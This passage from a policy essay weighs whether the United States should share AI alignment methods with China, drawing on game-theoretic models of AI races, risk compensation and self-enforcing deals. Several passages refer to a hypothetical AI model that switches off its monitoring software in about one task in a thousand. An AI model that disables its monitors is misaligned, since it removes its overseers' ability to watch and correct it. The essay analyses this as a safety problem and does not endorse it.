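Sharing might also earn goodwill. Rendall and colleagues think it would show that the United States wants to cooperate and avoid a race. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member quoted by the Center for American Progress, sees honesty about what Americans are observing as "a huge way to influence China". The think tank suggested that American officials begin with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack and let the Chinese side ask questions.

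This hope is in some tension with the argument from self-interest. If sharing a method would make the United States safer, Beijing can explain the gift without concluding that Washington means well. The gift might still reduce suspicion, because it would come with no demand that China slow down, and Chinese researchers could examine a published method themselves.

It is less clear that China would give anything back. Thorbecke cites figures from the research group Concordia AI showing that monthly output of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. Americans can learn from those papers, and Sheehan expects that future breakthroughs could come from China. But Chinese researchers have their own reasons to do this work, so American openness may not have caused the increase. American companies have published some of their alignment research for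 years without getting Chinese restraint in return.

### Rewarding a refusal

The benefit of publishing an alignment method doesn't depend on China keeping a promise. That answers much of the complaint, acknowledged by the Center for American Progress, that China would not act in good faith and nobody could enforce an agreement with it. Critics could still say that if China refuses every limit and gets the method anyway, it learns that it gains by refusing.

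The think tank's report quotes Bessent as saying on 8 September that the United States can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". If he is right, withholding an alignment method would not get China to restrain itself and would leave Chinese models more dangerous. This argument is much less persuasive to someone who thinks China might accept limits if offered enough in return. China would have little reason to accept limits in exchange for the next method if it had received all the earlier ones without conditions.

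For now, though, the United States is not seeking limits that China could be rewarded for refusing. At the time of the Shenzhen summit, Trump rejected global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). An alignment method withheld for a deal that Washington has not proposed may be obsolete by the time anyone makes an offer.

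## The case for not sharing at all

Opponents of sharing doubt that the United States would be safer if China had the alignment method, which people who would trade it and people who would give it away both believe. They argue that the method could make Chinese AI more capable as well as safer, and that China might use safer systems so much more boldly that the total danger would grow. On this view, the United States should keep the method even if it has no hope of a deal.

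Few people defend sharing nothing at all. Most arguments for that position come from writers who favour talking to China about AI but would withhold some or all technical methods.

### Safety research that makes AI more capable

Many techniques for making AI safer can also make it more powerful, according to *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from RAND, an American policy research organisation. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained to give more of the kinds they prefer. The technique works whatever the raters prefer, so it could teach a model Chinese Communist Party ideology as easily as a commitment to freedom.

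A developer can also use a test to train a model. If the test measures how well the model attacks computer networks, the developer can run it repeatedly during training and reinforce the behavior that scores well.

Interpretability research is a less obvious case. Researchers in this field try to work out which internal computations produce a model's answers, largely to show that a system is safe enough for its intended use. RAND reports that in a few cases their discoveries have also inspired new architectures (the basic designs of AI systems) that were more efficient but no safer. Efficiency matters most to developers who are short of computing power, as Chinese companies are because of American export controls. An American who hoped to help inspectors by publishing an explanation of how models store facts might therefore also help a Chinese company get more out of its chips. A few cases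 don't show how often this happens, but a leader can't easily tell in advance which findings will have this effect.

Some alignment methods strengthen a rival without making its models smarter. In the earlier hypothetical case, an American company's model switched off its monitoring software about once in a thousand tasks. A power company that gave such a model 10,000 tasks a day could expect about ten failures a day, and would probably refuse to use it. After the fix, it could expect one failure every ten days. The power company, or an army, could then trust the model with work that had been too risky.

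Fear of misbehaviour may already be keeping powerful models out of use. Thorbecke notes that employees of Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly worry that unreleased models are becoming too powerful to launch safely. A company in that position might gain more from a better alignment method than from a more intelligent model. If Chinese companies reach the same point, an American method could let them release their best systems. RAND expects that more controllable AI would spread into important civilian and military work, which would make China a more formidable competitor.

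The Center for American Progress disagrees, since it thinks better alignment gives no country a long-term advantage. RAND concedes that skilled Chinese researchers will probably discover most of the same techniques eventually, and Sheehan likewise describes them as very inventive despite having far less computing power. But RAND argues that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if progress at the top companies speeds up. Plan A's critic estimates that American models are about eight months ahead, so a method that brought Chinese developers two months closer would erase a quarter of that lead.

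### Where cooperation gives least away

A leader with these worries could still cooperate on some kinds of safety work. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, by Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues, compares four areas. The table gives the paper's ratings of each area for four risks of cooperation.

| Area of work | Advances the most capable AI | Helps the rival in particular | Reveals other sensitive information | Gives an opening for harm |
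|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification mechanisms are ways to check a claim about an AI system or its hardware, such as how much computing power a training run used. They are good candidates for sharing because checking a claim rarely improves the system. The two sides can also agree in advance on what the checks may reveal. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, let countries fly over each other's territory only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

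Inspectors in a data centre might still notice how its owner protects it, and a rival that helped design the checking equipment might build in a hidden flaw that would let it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the equipment in the open and paying outsiders to find such flaws.

Shared protocols are written procedures for tasks such as assessing a model before release or reporting an incident. They get the lowest rating for every risk because they mostly record what both sides already know. The main danger is political, because governments and companies have sometimes used international standards to favour themselves.

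Evaluations are riskier because testers often try to get the best performance out of a model, and a rival could use the same methods to improve its own. Telling models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks, and developers have since built that instruction into some products. Tests for skill in cyberattacks or weapons design can also involve knowledge that a government would not want to share. A partner could tamper with shared infrastructure, such as a joint computing cluster, or use it to build something harmful.

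Bucknall and colleagues rated only the risks of cooperation and did not compare the benefits. They do not advise governments to avoid the two riskier areas. They also did not rate methods for training models to behave better, which a trailing rival would probably want most. They mention reinforcement learning from human feedback mainly as an example of safety work that also improves performance.

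Verification methods and protocols would help two governments run an agreement, but China would be unlikely to accept a two-year compute cap in return for a better form for reporting incidents. RAND thinks it is safer to avoid technical matters and discuss subjects such as risk management and incident reporting, but these would also give the United States little to trade. The United States might even learn more than it taught in such discussions, since all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some kind of incident reporting.

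### How safer AI can lead to more risk

Even if the method would not make Chinese models more capable or more widely useful at the expense of China's rivals, opponents of sharing would still worry about risk compensation. This means taking more risks because a safety measure has made each one less dangerous. RAND compares safety technology to seatbelts and brakes that might let Chinese organisations drive faster and more dangerously. American officials had a similar fear when they decided not to share nuclear-weapon locks with Pakistan.

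The earlier illustration, in which the rival had a 10% chance of causing a shared catastrophe, shows how this could happen. Suppose that the 10% came from ten deployments of powerful AI, each with a risk of just over 1%. An American method halves the risk of each deployment, but China responds by deploying three times as often. Its total risk then rises from 10% to 14.6%. With the leader's own 2% included, the chance of at least one catastrophe rises from 11.8% to 16.3%, instead of falling to 6.9% as expected from free sharing.

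In this example, the method would do net harm only if China more than doubled its deployments. If a weaker method made each deployment 25% safer, as in Sheehan's rough test for what to share, a one-third increase in deployments would cancel the benefit. His test compares a technique's effects on safety and capability, but leaves out changes in the rival's behaviour.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) use a formal model to work out when such a response is likely. Two states compete to be first to use a new technology successfully. Each has a knowledge level from 1 to 3 and some chance of rising to the next level in every period. Each can see the other's level.

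In each period, a state either waits or deploys the technology. A state that deploys can choose the most powerful version its knowledge allows or a weaker version it understands better. The more powerful version improves its chance of winning but raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt both sides. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can use it without risk, which gives states below that level a reason to wait.

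Each state loses 1 point if there is a disaster, nothing if it wins the race, and between 0 and 1 point if its rival wins. Stafford and colleagues call this last penalty enmity. At an enmity of 0.3, losing the race is about a third as bad for a state as a disaster. They look for patterns of behaviour that neither state would want to depart from, and where there are several, they study the least dangerous one.

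Making the powerful version safer reduces the chance of a disaster if both states behave as before. But a state that had been waiting, or using the weaker version, may decide that the powerful one is now worth the risk. Its competitor, now more likely to lose by holding back, may then take more risk too.

Stafford and colleagues show the result for a race between a state at level 2 and one at level 1. With an enmity of 0.3, both states use their most powerful version if each use has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Between 17% and 20%, the trailing state waits. Above about 20%, the leader waits as well, and if the trailing state catches up, both use only the weaker version.

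With these settings, a safety advance can make disaster much more likely in the model. When the powerful version has a 22% chance of disaster each time a state uses it, the chance that the race ever ends in disaster is only about 4%, because neither state uses that version until it has mastered the technology. If a safety advance cuts the 22% to 16%, both states use the powerful version immediately, and the overall chance of disaster rises to about 17%. Even an advance that cut the 22% to 6% would leave the overall chance slightly higher than it was without the advance.

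With an enmity of 0.6, the same advance makes disaster less likely. The states are so averse to losing that they already use the powerful version when its risk is 22%, and the overall chance of disaster is about 24%. Cutting the risk of each use to 16% lowers the overall chance to about 17%, because neither state can become any less cautious.

Sharing is therefore most likely to backfire when fear of an accident is holding the rival back and the shared method removes that fear without making the technology safe. It is most likely to help when the rival would deploy its most powerful systems anyway. So sharing is safer between bitter enemies than between mild rivals, although bitter enemies are in more danger to begin with.

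The reversal also appears in versions of the model with more than two states, with disasters that harm only the state responsible, and with no perfectly safe level of knowledge. But in the model, the technology becomes safer for both states, whereas sharing a method the leader already uses changes only the rival's risk. The exact percentages therefore don't apply to that kind of sharing, though the reasoning about the rival's choice still does.

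Stafford and colleagues do not rule out sharing safety research, but they suggest that it would sometimes be better to wait until the research can greatly reduce the danger, because a small improvement may do more to encourage deployment than to prevent accidents. They also suggest that researchers could work on making a less powerful version safer, so that states have a reason to choose it.

### Other models of the same choice

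More recent economic models partly support the worry. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that profit from better technology but might cause a disaster that ends all profits. When the risk is low compared with the profits from going further, each company continues whatever the other does, but when the risk is high, each prefers to stop if the other stops. A method that made development less dangerous could therefore remove a company's reason to stop. Fudenberg and Koh think the model may also apply to competition between the United States and China.

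*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a later paper by the same economists, complicates this. In its model, safety research raises the level of capability that is safe to reach, and a company runs a risk only if it goes beyond that level. Reducing the risk beyond the safe level again favours racing, but faster safety research favours restraint, because companies can keep advancing while staying within what is safe. An alignment method that helped Chinese researchers solve the next safety problem sooner might therefore do more good than one that only reduced the risk of going beyond the safe level.

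A state's position in the race may matter too. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested whether people in a simulated race respond mainly to the level of risk, their own attitude to risk, or how the competition is going. As the title indicates, falling behind led people to develop AI unsafely. If governments behave like the participants, making AI safer may affect China's choices less than how far behind China believes it is.

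Stafford and colleagues found something similar among highly hostile states. A trailing state that could win with its current technology may take a dangerous gamble, but might use a safer version if it caught up. In that case, a method that also made China more capable could reduce the shared risk. The result reverses if the trailing state is too far behind to win by gambling, because catching up would make it more dangerous.

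### Whether China is holding back

The risk-compensation argument holds only if China is cautious about AI now, since a country that already takes every risk can't take more. Some evidence suggests it is. Thorbecke reports that the Chinese company Zhipu carried out security reviews before releasing the weights of its GLM 5.3 model in stages. A government framework published in September added loss of control to its list of AI risks. Thorbecke also argues that Chinese officials have little reason to let autonomous machines operate unchecked if doing so might threaten the party's power. If an alignment method convinced these officials that the machines would stay obedient, they could lose one of their main reasons for going slowly.

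Military AI is the clearest example. Stafford and colleagues note that major powers have held back from fully autonomous weapons because they fear terrible mistakes. If AI systems became somewhat safer, governments might deploy such weapons while the risk was still large. In November, Bessent announced an understanding that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI. That understanding might also be harder to maintain if the machines seemed reliable.

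Other evidence suggests that fear of accidents is not holding Chinese developers back much. Thorbecke cites figures showing that they have rarely published safety reports with their models. A company that releases models without much testing would probably release them with or without an American alignment method, so the method would make those releases safer. But missing reports are weak evidence of missing tests, and we can infer little about an army's attitude to an autonomous weapon from a company's attitude to a chatbot.

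### What a cap would change

People who favour conditional sharing can reply to the risk-compensation argument that the United States should share the method only if China accepts a limit that prevents it from responding to safer AI by taking more risks. In the illustration with ten deployments, a limit that stopped China from adding more would reduce the total risk to about 7%, instead of letting it rise to 16.3%. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a similar pact, in which the trailing state agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. They find that such a pact can sometimes reduce the risk.

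For the reply to work, the cap has to limit whatever China would otherwise do more of. The hypothetical bargain at the beginning would bar China from using more computing power to train a model than it used in its largest training run so far. That might stop China from building a more dangerous model, but it could still run its existing models on three times as many tasks, or put them in charge of weapons. A cap on the total number of chips in data centres would restrict use as well as training, but the army could still use those chips for the riskiest tasks. Preventing that would require separate rules about where China could deploy AI.

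The cap would also have to last long enough. China would keep the method permanently, but when the two-year cap ended it could train and deploy as much as it liked. The bargain would then have postponed the extra risk, and the value of that delay would depend largely on how much safer researchers had made the systems in the meantime. The United States would also need a way to check that China was obeying the cap.

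Limits on China alone might not be enough. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, one state's decision to use a more powerful system pressures the other to do the same, so an unrestrained American programme could give China a reason to break its promise. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that restraint by one company achieves much less than a rule that binds all companies.

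Gan also uses the model to compare safety work with limits on speed. Three companies race through a period in which AI takes over more and more AI research. The chance of catastrophe is 75%, a figure from the AI Futures Project. Making every company spend 25% of its computing power on safety research, instead of 5%, lowers that chance to 53.6%. A common limit on the share of computing power used to make models more capable lowers it to 4.1% and lengthens the period from 18 months to 69. These numbers depend on assumptions that nobody can yet test, but they suggest why a limit might matter more than the alignment method shared in exchange for it.

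That result only partly supports the traders. Extra safety research still reduces the risk in Gan's model, so the result does not support the claim that safer AI makes a race more dangerous. If most of the benefit comes from the cap, the United States could offer something else in exchange for it. The traders would reply that chips, money and model access would strengthen China more than most alignment methods would. That reply is convincing for a narrow fix, such as one that stops models from disabling their monitors. It is weak for an interpretability finding that leads to more efficient models, and a cap on chips would not prevent those efficiency gains.

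The reply also works only if China accepts a cap and the United States asks for one. SCSP reports that China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call for a slowdown as "fearmongering", while Trump called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would only benefit China. After the September summit, Trump said he still intended to outpace China. Someone who fears risk compensation would therefore withhold the method for now, and would have reason to reconsider only if both governments became willing to discuss limits.

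## When both sides would keep such a bargain

No court could enforce a deal between Washington and Beijing to trade alignment methods for restraint. The deal would have to be self-enforcing, meaning each side would keep it because it expected to do worse by breaking it. Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* uses a formal model to work out when a leader and a trailing rival would both keep a deal in which the leader shares knowledge in exchange for the rival's restraint.

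The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building weapons. The paper is a preliminary draft from July 2022, and the Centre for the Governance of AI's publication list, *International institutions and agreements*, still includes that version. In the model, the leader trades general knowledge about AI, so the results need some adjustment before they apply to alignment methods.

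### The race and the deal

Two states build up knowledge of AI one discovery at a time, and one starts ahead. If either learns enough, it reaches transformative AI, a breakthrough that would change the balance of power between states. Neither knows how many discoveries that will take. Each new discovery at the frontier has the same chance of being the decisive one.

In every period, each state decides whether to do research. Research costs money and gives the state a chance of making one discovery. It also carries a separate chance of an accident that harms both states, for example because a new system behaves unexpectedly. Both states then see what happened. If neither has reached transformative AI, the state with more knowledge decides how much of its extra knowledge to give the other, and the next period begins.

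Every discovery brings in the same income in each later period. The leader gets all of that income if it alone has the discovery and half if both states have it, so sharing a discovery halves the leader's income from it. In every period after one state reaches transformative AI first, that state gets an extra benefit and the other suffers a loss.

Without an agreement, the states usually race. If ordinary discoveries are profitable enough, both keep going until one wins. Otherwise, a state that falls too far behind gives up.

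Under the deal, the trailing state does no research. The leader continues its research and shares one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. It keeps the final discovery, which produces transformative AI. If the leader makes any discovery before that one and shares nothing, or the trailing state does any research, both go back to racing and never cooperate again.

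The leader is guaranteed to reach transformative AI first, and the trailing state keeps gaining knowledge without paying for research. Both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is trying out new technology. A real agreement would need some way to measure a "discovery". Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could simply hand over all its research up to a certain date.

### Why the gap can be too large as well as too small

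A state that is far behind gives up little by leaving the race, so a large gap may make a deal easier. Stafford and Trager call this the Hopeless Laggard effect, which occurs when ordinary discoveries bring in little income. A state that is far enough behind then either drops out without getting anything in return or accepts a deal. The leader may be willing to offer a deal even to a rival with almost no chance of winning, because that rival's research could still cause accidents that hurt the leader.

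*Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (Trager, 2024) presents a related model in which a state that learns it is far behind may concede the race to its opponent, which lowers the risk. A state that overestimates its rival may instead invest too much in capability and too little in safety.

When ordinary discoveries bring in more income, a large gap can prevent a deal. The trailing state would do research even with no hope of reaching transformative AI first, because the discoveries pay for themselves. The leader would rather keep all the income from its own discoveries than share them to restrain a rival that can't catch up. It will share only if the rival is close enough to have a real chance of winning, but a rival that is very close would rather try to win. A deal therefore needs a gap that is neither too small nor too large, which Stafford and Trager call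 the Goldilocks effect. If discoveries bring in still more income, no deal is possible at any gap.

The Goldilocks effect also requires frequent discoveries, each with only a small chance of producing transformative AI, and high stakes in the race. High stakes make the leader more afraid of being overtaken, and so more willing to make concessions, although they also make the trailing state more reluctant to give up.

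### A worked example

One of the paper's examples uses the following numbers. Research costs 1 point per period, and the other payoffs are in the same points.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Value now of 1 point received next period | 0.95 |
| ν | Chance that a state doing research makes a discovery in a period | 0.4 |
| θ | Chance that a new discovery at the frontier produces transformative AI | 0.1 |
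| λϕ | Harm from an accident (λ) times its chance in a period of research (ϕ) | 0.25 |
| α | Total income per period from one discovery | 0.9 |
| τ | Winner's benefit per period from transformative AI | 1 |
| κ | Loser's cost per period | 4 |

With these numbers, 1 point in every later period is worth 0.95/0.05 = 19 points now. When both states have a discovery, each gains 0.45 points a period from it, or about 8.6 points now. A state that loses the race gives up 4 points a period, or 76 points now.

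Under the deal, the leader's accidents cost the trailing state an average of 0.25 points per period. The 36% chance that the leader makes an ordinary discovery and hands over an older one adds an average of 3.1 points per period, while the 4% chance that the leader reaches transformative AI subtracts an average of 3. The trailing state therefore loses about 0.2 points per period, or about 2.4 over the life of the deal after discounting. It will accept that loss if it expects to do worse by racing.

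Stafford and Trager plot which state would cooperate at each gap. Solving their model with the same numbers gives the totals below, which show the same pattern. The leader's totals apply just after it makes an ordinary discovery and must decide whether to share it. All the totals exclude income a state would receive whatever it chose.

| Gap in discoveries | Trailing state keeps the deal | Trailing state races | Leader shares | Leader refuses and races | Result |
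|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.4 | 1.7 | 26.8 | 23.7 | Trailing state defects |
| 2 | −2.4 | −4.7 | 26.8 | 26.0 | Both keep the deal |
| 3 | −2.4 | −8.2 | 26.8 | 27.3 | Leader defects |

When the gap is 1, the trailing state has a good enough chance of overtaking the leader that it prefers to race. When the gap is 2, it would rather accept the leader's knowledge than race, and the leader is still worried enough to share it. When the gap is 3 or more, the leader feels safe enough to keep its discoveries to itself.

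If the penalty for losing is only 1 point per period instead of 4, the deal fails at every gap. The trailing state would accept it even when only one discovery behind, because losing is no longer so bad. But the leader also has less to fear, and at a gap of 1 it would get 27.9 points by refusing to share, compared with 26.8 by sharing. An American government that saw defeat by China as tolerable would have little reason to share alignment advances in exchange for restraint.

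The income from ordinary discoveries matters just as much. If it were 0.4 points per period instead of 0.9, and the other numbers in the table stayed the same, the leader would share even with a very distant rival.

The deal at a gap of 2 is also fragile, since the leader gains only 0.8 points by sharing. In some other cases a deal works over a range of gaps, but a small change in the payoffs could change a government's decision.

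### Cheating in secret

So far, we have assumed that each state can see everything the other does. Stafford and Trager also consider a trailing state that can do research secretly while it continues to receive the leader's knowledge. It can't make much use of its secret discoveries without revealing them, and an accident would also expose it. But if its research went well, it might reach transformative AI first, and if it didn't, the state would be no further behind than before.

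In some cases the trailing state is so tempted to cheat that the leader expects it to, and so never agrees to share. In other cases the deal can work even though the leader can't check for secret research. If transformative AI is a long way off, or accidents are very likely or very damaging, a small chance of winning may not justify the cost and danger of secret research. Large-scale cheating would probably also be visible, since it would take a lot of staff and equipment.

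The leader could also cheat by hiding its discoveries, and the trailing state would then not know when the leader owed it something. Stafford and Trager therefore test a deal in which the leader hands over one discovery at fixed intervals, whether or not it has made a new one. This deal can also be self-enforcing, but there is always some chance that bad luck will end it. If the leader made no discoveries for a long time, the gap would close and the leader would have nothing left to give. The trailing state couldn't tell whether the leader was unlucky or dishonest, so it would go back to racing.

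In each version, only one side's behaviour is hidden, so neither shows that a deal would work if both sides could cheat in secret. Stafford and Trager think real agreements will often need some ability to detect cheating, at least when it is on a large scale.

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* reaches a less hopeful result about secrecy. It considers two companies that both slow down, with neither paying the other. Each sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model. If the risk of disaster is low, neither will keep to a slow pace. If the risk is high enough, both can do so however long the delay before they see each other's progress. At intermediate risk, they can do so only if the delay is short, because a longer delay gives a company that speeds up in secret more time to build a lead before its rival responds.

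### Why knowledge can work where money fails

A leader could also pay its rival to stop doing research. If the leader paid everything upfront, the rival could take the money and carry on, so the leader would want to pay in instalments. But the leader would keep making discoveries while the rival made none, and the gap would grow. Eventually the rival would be too far behind to race effectively, and the leader would have no reason to keep paying.

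The rival can foresee this, so it would break the deal and start racing shortly before it lost its chance. The leader can foresee that too, and would stop sharing its alignment advances even earlier. By the same reasoning, both might see that the deal would fail at every earlier stage and never sign it. This is a commitment problem, because the leader can't credibly promise to keep sharing once it no longer needs to.

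Sharing knowledge avoids this problem because each transfer keeps the rival close enough to threaten to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep sharing. Stafford and Trager find deals that work with knowledge but not with money when discoveries come quickly and transformative AI is far away. They also find cases where only money works. For example, if discoveries are slow, the payments may last so long that the rival doesn't want to break the deal.

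### How far behind China is

Estimates of the American lead vary with what the tests measure. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier. The British government's AI Security Institute found a smaller gap in hacking ability. It judged that two recent open Chinese models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026).

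Newer reports suggest a larger lead. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found another Chinese model significantly worse than the latest frontier models at hacking tasks. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

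Nobody can convert these months into the discoveries in Stafford and Trager's model, so they don't show whether the gap is too small, too large or about right for a bargain. A lead in months may also be the wrong measure. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the real American advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute. Parrack expects this advantage to speed up American progress more as AI systems take over more research. If so, China could be much further from winning than an eight-month gap suggests, and Washington would have less reason to offer it alignment advances in exchange for restraint. A RAND report, separate from the commentary discussed earlier, models gaps in technology quality, deployment and hardware separately, so a rival could be close in one and far behind in another.

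tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They point out that some of China's progress comes from the United States, through smuggled chips, distillation and espionage. Stafford and Trager's model has no such leaks, since knowledge moves only when the leader shares it. A China that could get much of the same knowledge without permission would have less to gain from a deal and less to lose by breaking it.

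*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how those leaks affect an agreement between the two countries to pause. The trailing country starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader. If only the leader stops, the trailing country takes 12 months to catch up, because there is less left to copy as the gap closes. If both pause, their computing power keeps growing, so after two years the trailing country could secretly resume development and catch up in 5.7 months, even though the visible gap had not changed.

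The leader then has less time to notice and respond, so it needs more intensive monitoring. In Gan's main example, monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to either country after about 19 months. That date would come much sooner if the trailing country relied less on American knowledge and more on its own research. With the same computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and the two countries could not sustain a pause at all without cheaper monitoring. The payoffs in the example are invented, so the dates are only illustrative. But Gan's result suggests that a lead that looks stable on a chart may leave Washington little time to respond if China breaks a deal.

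### What changes when the payment is alignment

Stafford and Trager's argument for offering knowledge instead of money depends on the knowledge keeping the trailing state in the race. An alignment method that didn't improve capability would not do that. If China stopped developing AI while the United States continued, the gap would grow just as it would if the United States paid in money, and the same commitment problem could return. This kind of deal would be more stable if the method also improved capability, which is the spillover that opponents of sharing fear.

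The model also leaves out investment in safety, although Stafford and Trager note that the pressure to cut corners would ease if a rival stopped competing. A state in the model can't choose to work more carefully, and a shared discovery doesn't make the state's later research less dangerous. In the later model of risk compensation by Stafford and colleagues, described in the last section, however, a technology can become safer.

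Another assumption is that knowledge from the leader carries no risk of accidents, because the leader has already tried it. That is doubtful for alignment, since a method that works on an American model may fail on a Chinese one. In the worked example, if each discovery the leader handed over brought the same expected harm from accidents as one period of research, the leader would no longer share at a gap of 2, and no gap would support a deal.

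In the model, the trailing state lets the leader go on alone and eventually win because it expects to lose anyway. Beijing, however, still wants to catch up. The model also includes accidents during development but treats transformative AI itself as a benefit to the state that has it. If the leader might lose control of that system, a deal that removed its only competitor could still end in catastrophe for both states.

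Mutual restraint would reduce that danger, but it may require the leader to give up its lead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threat of a renewed race can keep two companies at a slow pace permanently, as long as both do better that way than by racing. But in the main pattern of behaviour they study, a company that is behind races until it catches up, and the leader may pause to wait for it. An American government that wanted to stay ahead would not want to pause.

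Gan includes safety research and finds that it can make a pause last longer. Suppose both countries agree that the trailing one will match the leader's safety work, with inspectors checking that it does. The pause becomes safer and therefore more valuable, so each country has less reason to break it and more reason to pay for monitoring. In the main example, this lets the two countries sustain the pause for 25.5 months instead of 18.9.

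However, Gan assumes that the trailing country goes back to its own safety programme if either country breaks the agreement, even though it would still know any alignment method it had learned. If that method reduced the risk by the same proportion during a race, or during a secret advance, as it did during the pause, racing would be safer and the threat of a race would do less to deter either country from breaking the agreement. Gan does not calculate this case, but with the same equations and payoffs, the countries would need about 12.6 months to catch and answer a secret advance. They have only 12 months at the start, so the pause would never be sustainable.

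### A payment that loses value

Alignment advances are also worth less to the rival the more restraint the leader demands, because a country that stops developing AI has little use for better ways to align it. Stafford and Trager do not discuss this problem, which doesn't arise in their model because the rival can earn income from the leader's older discoveries without doing any research of its own.

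Suppose that an alignment method would be worth 7 points to China if it accepted no limits on AI development: 1 point from making its existing models safer and 6 from models it has yet to develop. Halting development completely would cost China 10 points. A partial cut would cost proportionally less, but it would also reduce the 6 points from future models in proportion. If the United States asked China to cut its development by half, the method would be worth 4 points and the cut would cost 5, so China would refuse. The largest cut it would accept is about 44%. In exchange for money worth 7 points, China would accept a cut of up to 70%, provided that it believed the United States would pay.

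Alignment methods are therefore better suited to trading for a cap or a slower pace than for a halt. In the opening hypothetical bargain, China could keep training models as large as its largest so far, and could use the American fix on all of them. It would also keep its engineers and data centres at work, so it could credibly threaten to drop the cap if the United States stopped sharing. Stafford and Trager similarly suggest that a real agreement might let the trailing state do related research as long as it stayed far enough from the forbidden technology.

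Shared alignment advances would still have some value during a complete halt. In Gan's model, existing systems remain dangerous during a pause, and safety knowledge makes them less so. A country that expected to resume development could also save an alignment method for later, although it might not work on more powerful models. These benefits are larger if the pause is short and the country already runs a lot of powerful AI, but they would do little to persuade China to stop for good.

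A leader that wanted a long halt would probably have to offer something else too, such as money, relief from export controls or access to its own models. A looser cap would make the alignment method worth more to China, but it would also give the United States more reason to share the method without getting anything in return, because China would still be developing models that could harm Americans.

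## Whether the threat to withhold is believable

A leader that offers a rival an alignment method with conditions is also threatening to withhold it if the rival refuses. In the race model, the leader had a selfish reason to carry out such a threat, because it earned more income from a discovery it kept to itself. But withholding an alignment method also leaves the leader exposed to the rival's accidents, so the leader may do better by sharing the method even after a refusal. A rival that expects this can reject every condition and wait for the method.

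### When the leader would share anyway

Let q be the chance that the rival causes a catastrophe without the method, and q′ the chance that it does so with the method. Let D be what the leader loses in that catastrophe, and c what the leader loses because sharing the method makes its rival stronger.

Suppose the rival has refused. If the leader keeps the method, its expected loss is qD. If it shares the method for nothing, its expected loss is q′D + c. The leader therefore gains by sharing, despite the refusal, whenever

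(q − q′)D > c.

For example, let q be 10%, q′ 4% and D 100 points. Sharing then reduces the leader's expected loss from a catastrophe by 6 points. If the competitive loss from sharing is 3 points, the leader ends up 3 points better off by sharing even with a rival that has promised nothing, so the rival should not believe the leader's threat to withhold. If the competitive loss is 8 points, sharing for nothing in return would leave the leader 2 points worse off, so the rival should believe the threat.

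The more a method lowers the shared risk, the less believable the threat to withhold it, so a leader has the least leverage with the methods that matter most for its own safety. If the method cut the rival's risk to 1%, sharing it would lower the leader's own risk by 9 points. That would outweigh a competitive loss of 8 points, and the leader would no longer have reason to withhold the method.

The leader must also prefer a deal to keeping the method. Suppose sharing the method brings the leader 6 points of benefit and 8 points of harm, and the rival's restraint is worth another 4 points to the leader. A deal then brings the leader 6 + 4 − 8, or 2 points. With the same benefits, a conditional offer works without any special commitment only if the harm from sharing is between 6 and 10 points. Below 6, the leader would share the method even without a deal, and above 10, it would keep the method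 even if the rival accepted.

China could only guess at these figures. If the method were worth 8 points to China, and China thought there was an even chance that Washington would share it even after a refusal, refusing would be worth 4 points on average. China would therefore accept restraint only if it lost less than 4 points by doing so. If it were sure that Washington would withhold the method, it would accept a loss of up to 8 points.

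The threat to withhold alignment advances is more believable from an American president who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely, or who expects China to respond to safer models by taking more risks. Such a president sees little benefit in sharing, but may also have little interest in asking for restraint. Officials who fear Chinese accidents want restraint more, but would find it harder to convince Beijing that they would withhold an advance that could prevent them. Still, Beijing couldn't assume they were bluffing, since governments have sometimes withheld things that protected everyone, as Indonesia did when it stopped sharing influenza viruses.

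### Schelling on threats that hurt both sides

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling explained why such threats are hard to make. The essay became the second chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

Sometimes a party threatens to do what it would do anyway. For a shop that threatens to match a competitor's price cut, matching may already be the best response. A leader that would suffer a competitive loss of 8 points by sharing is in the same position, and only needs to convince its rival that the figures are right.

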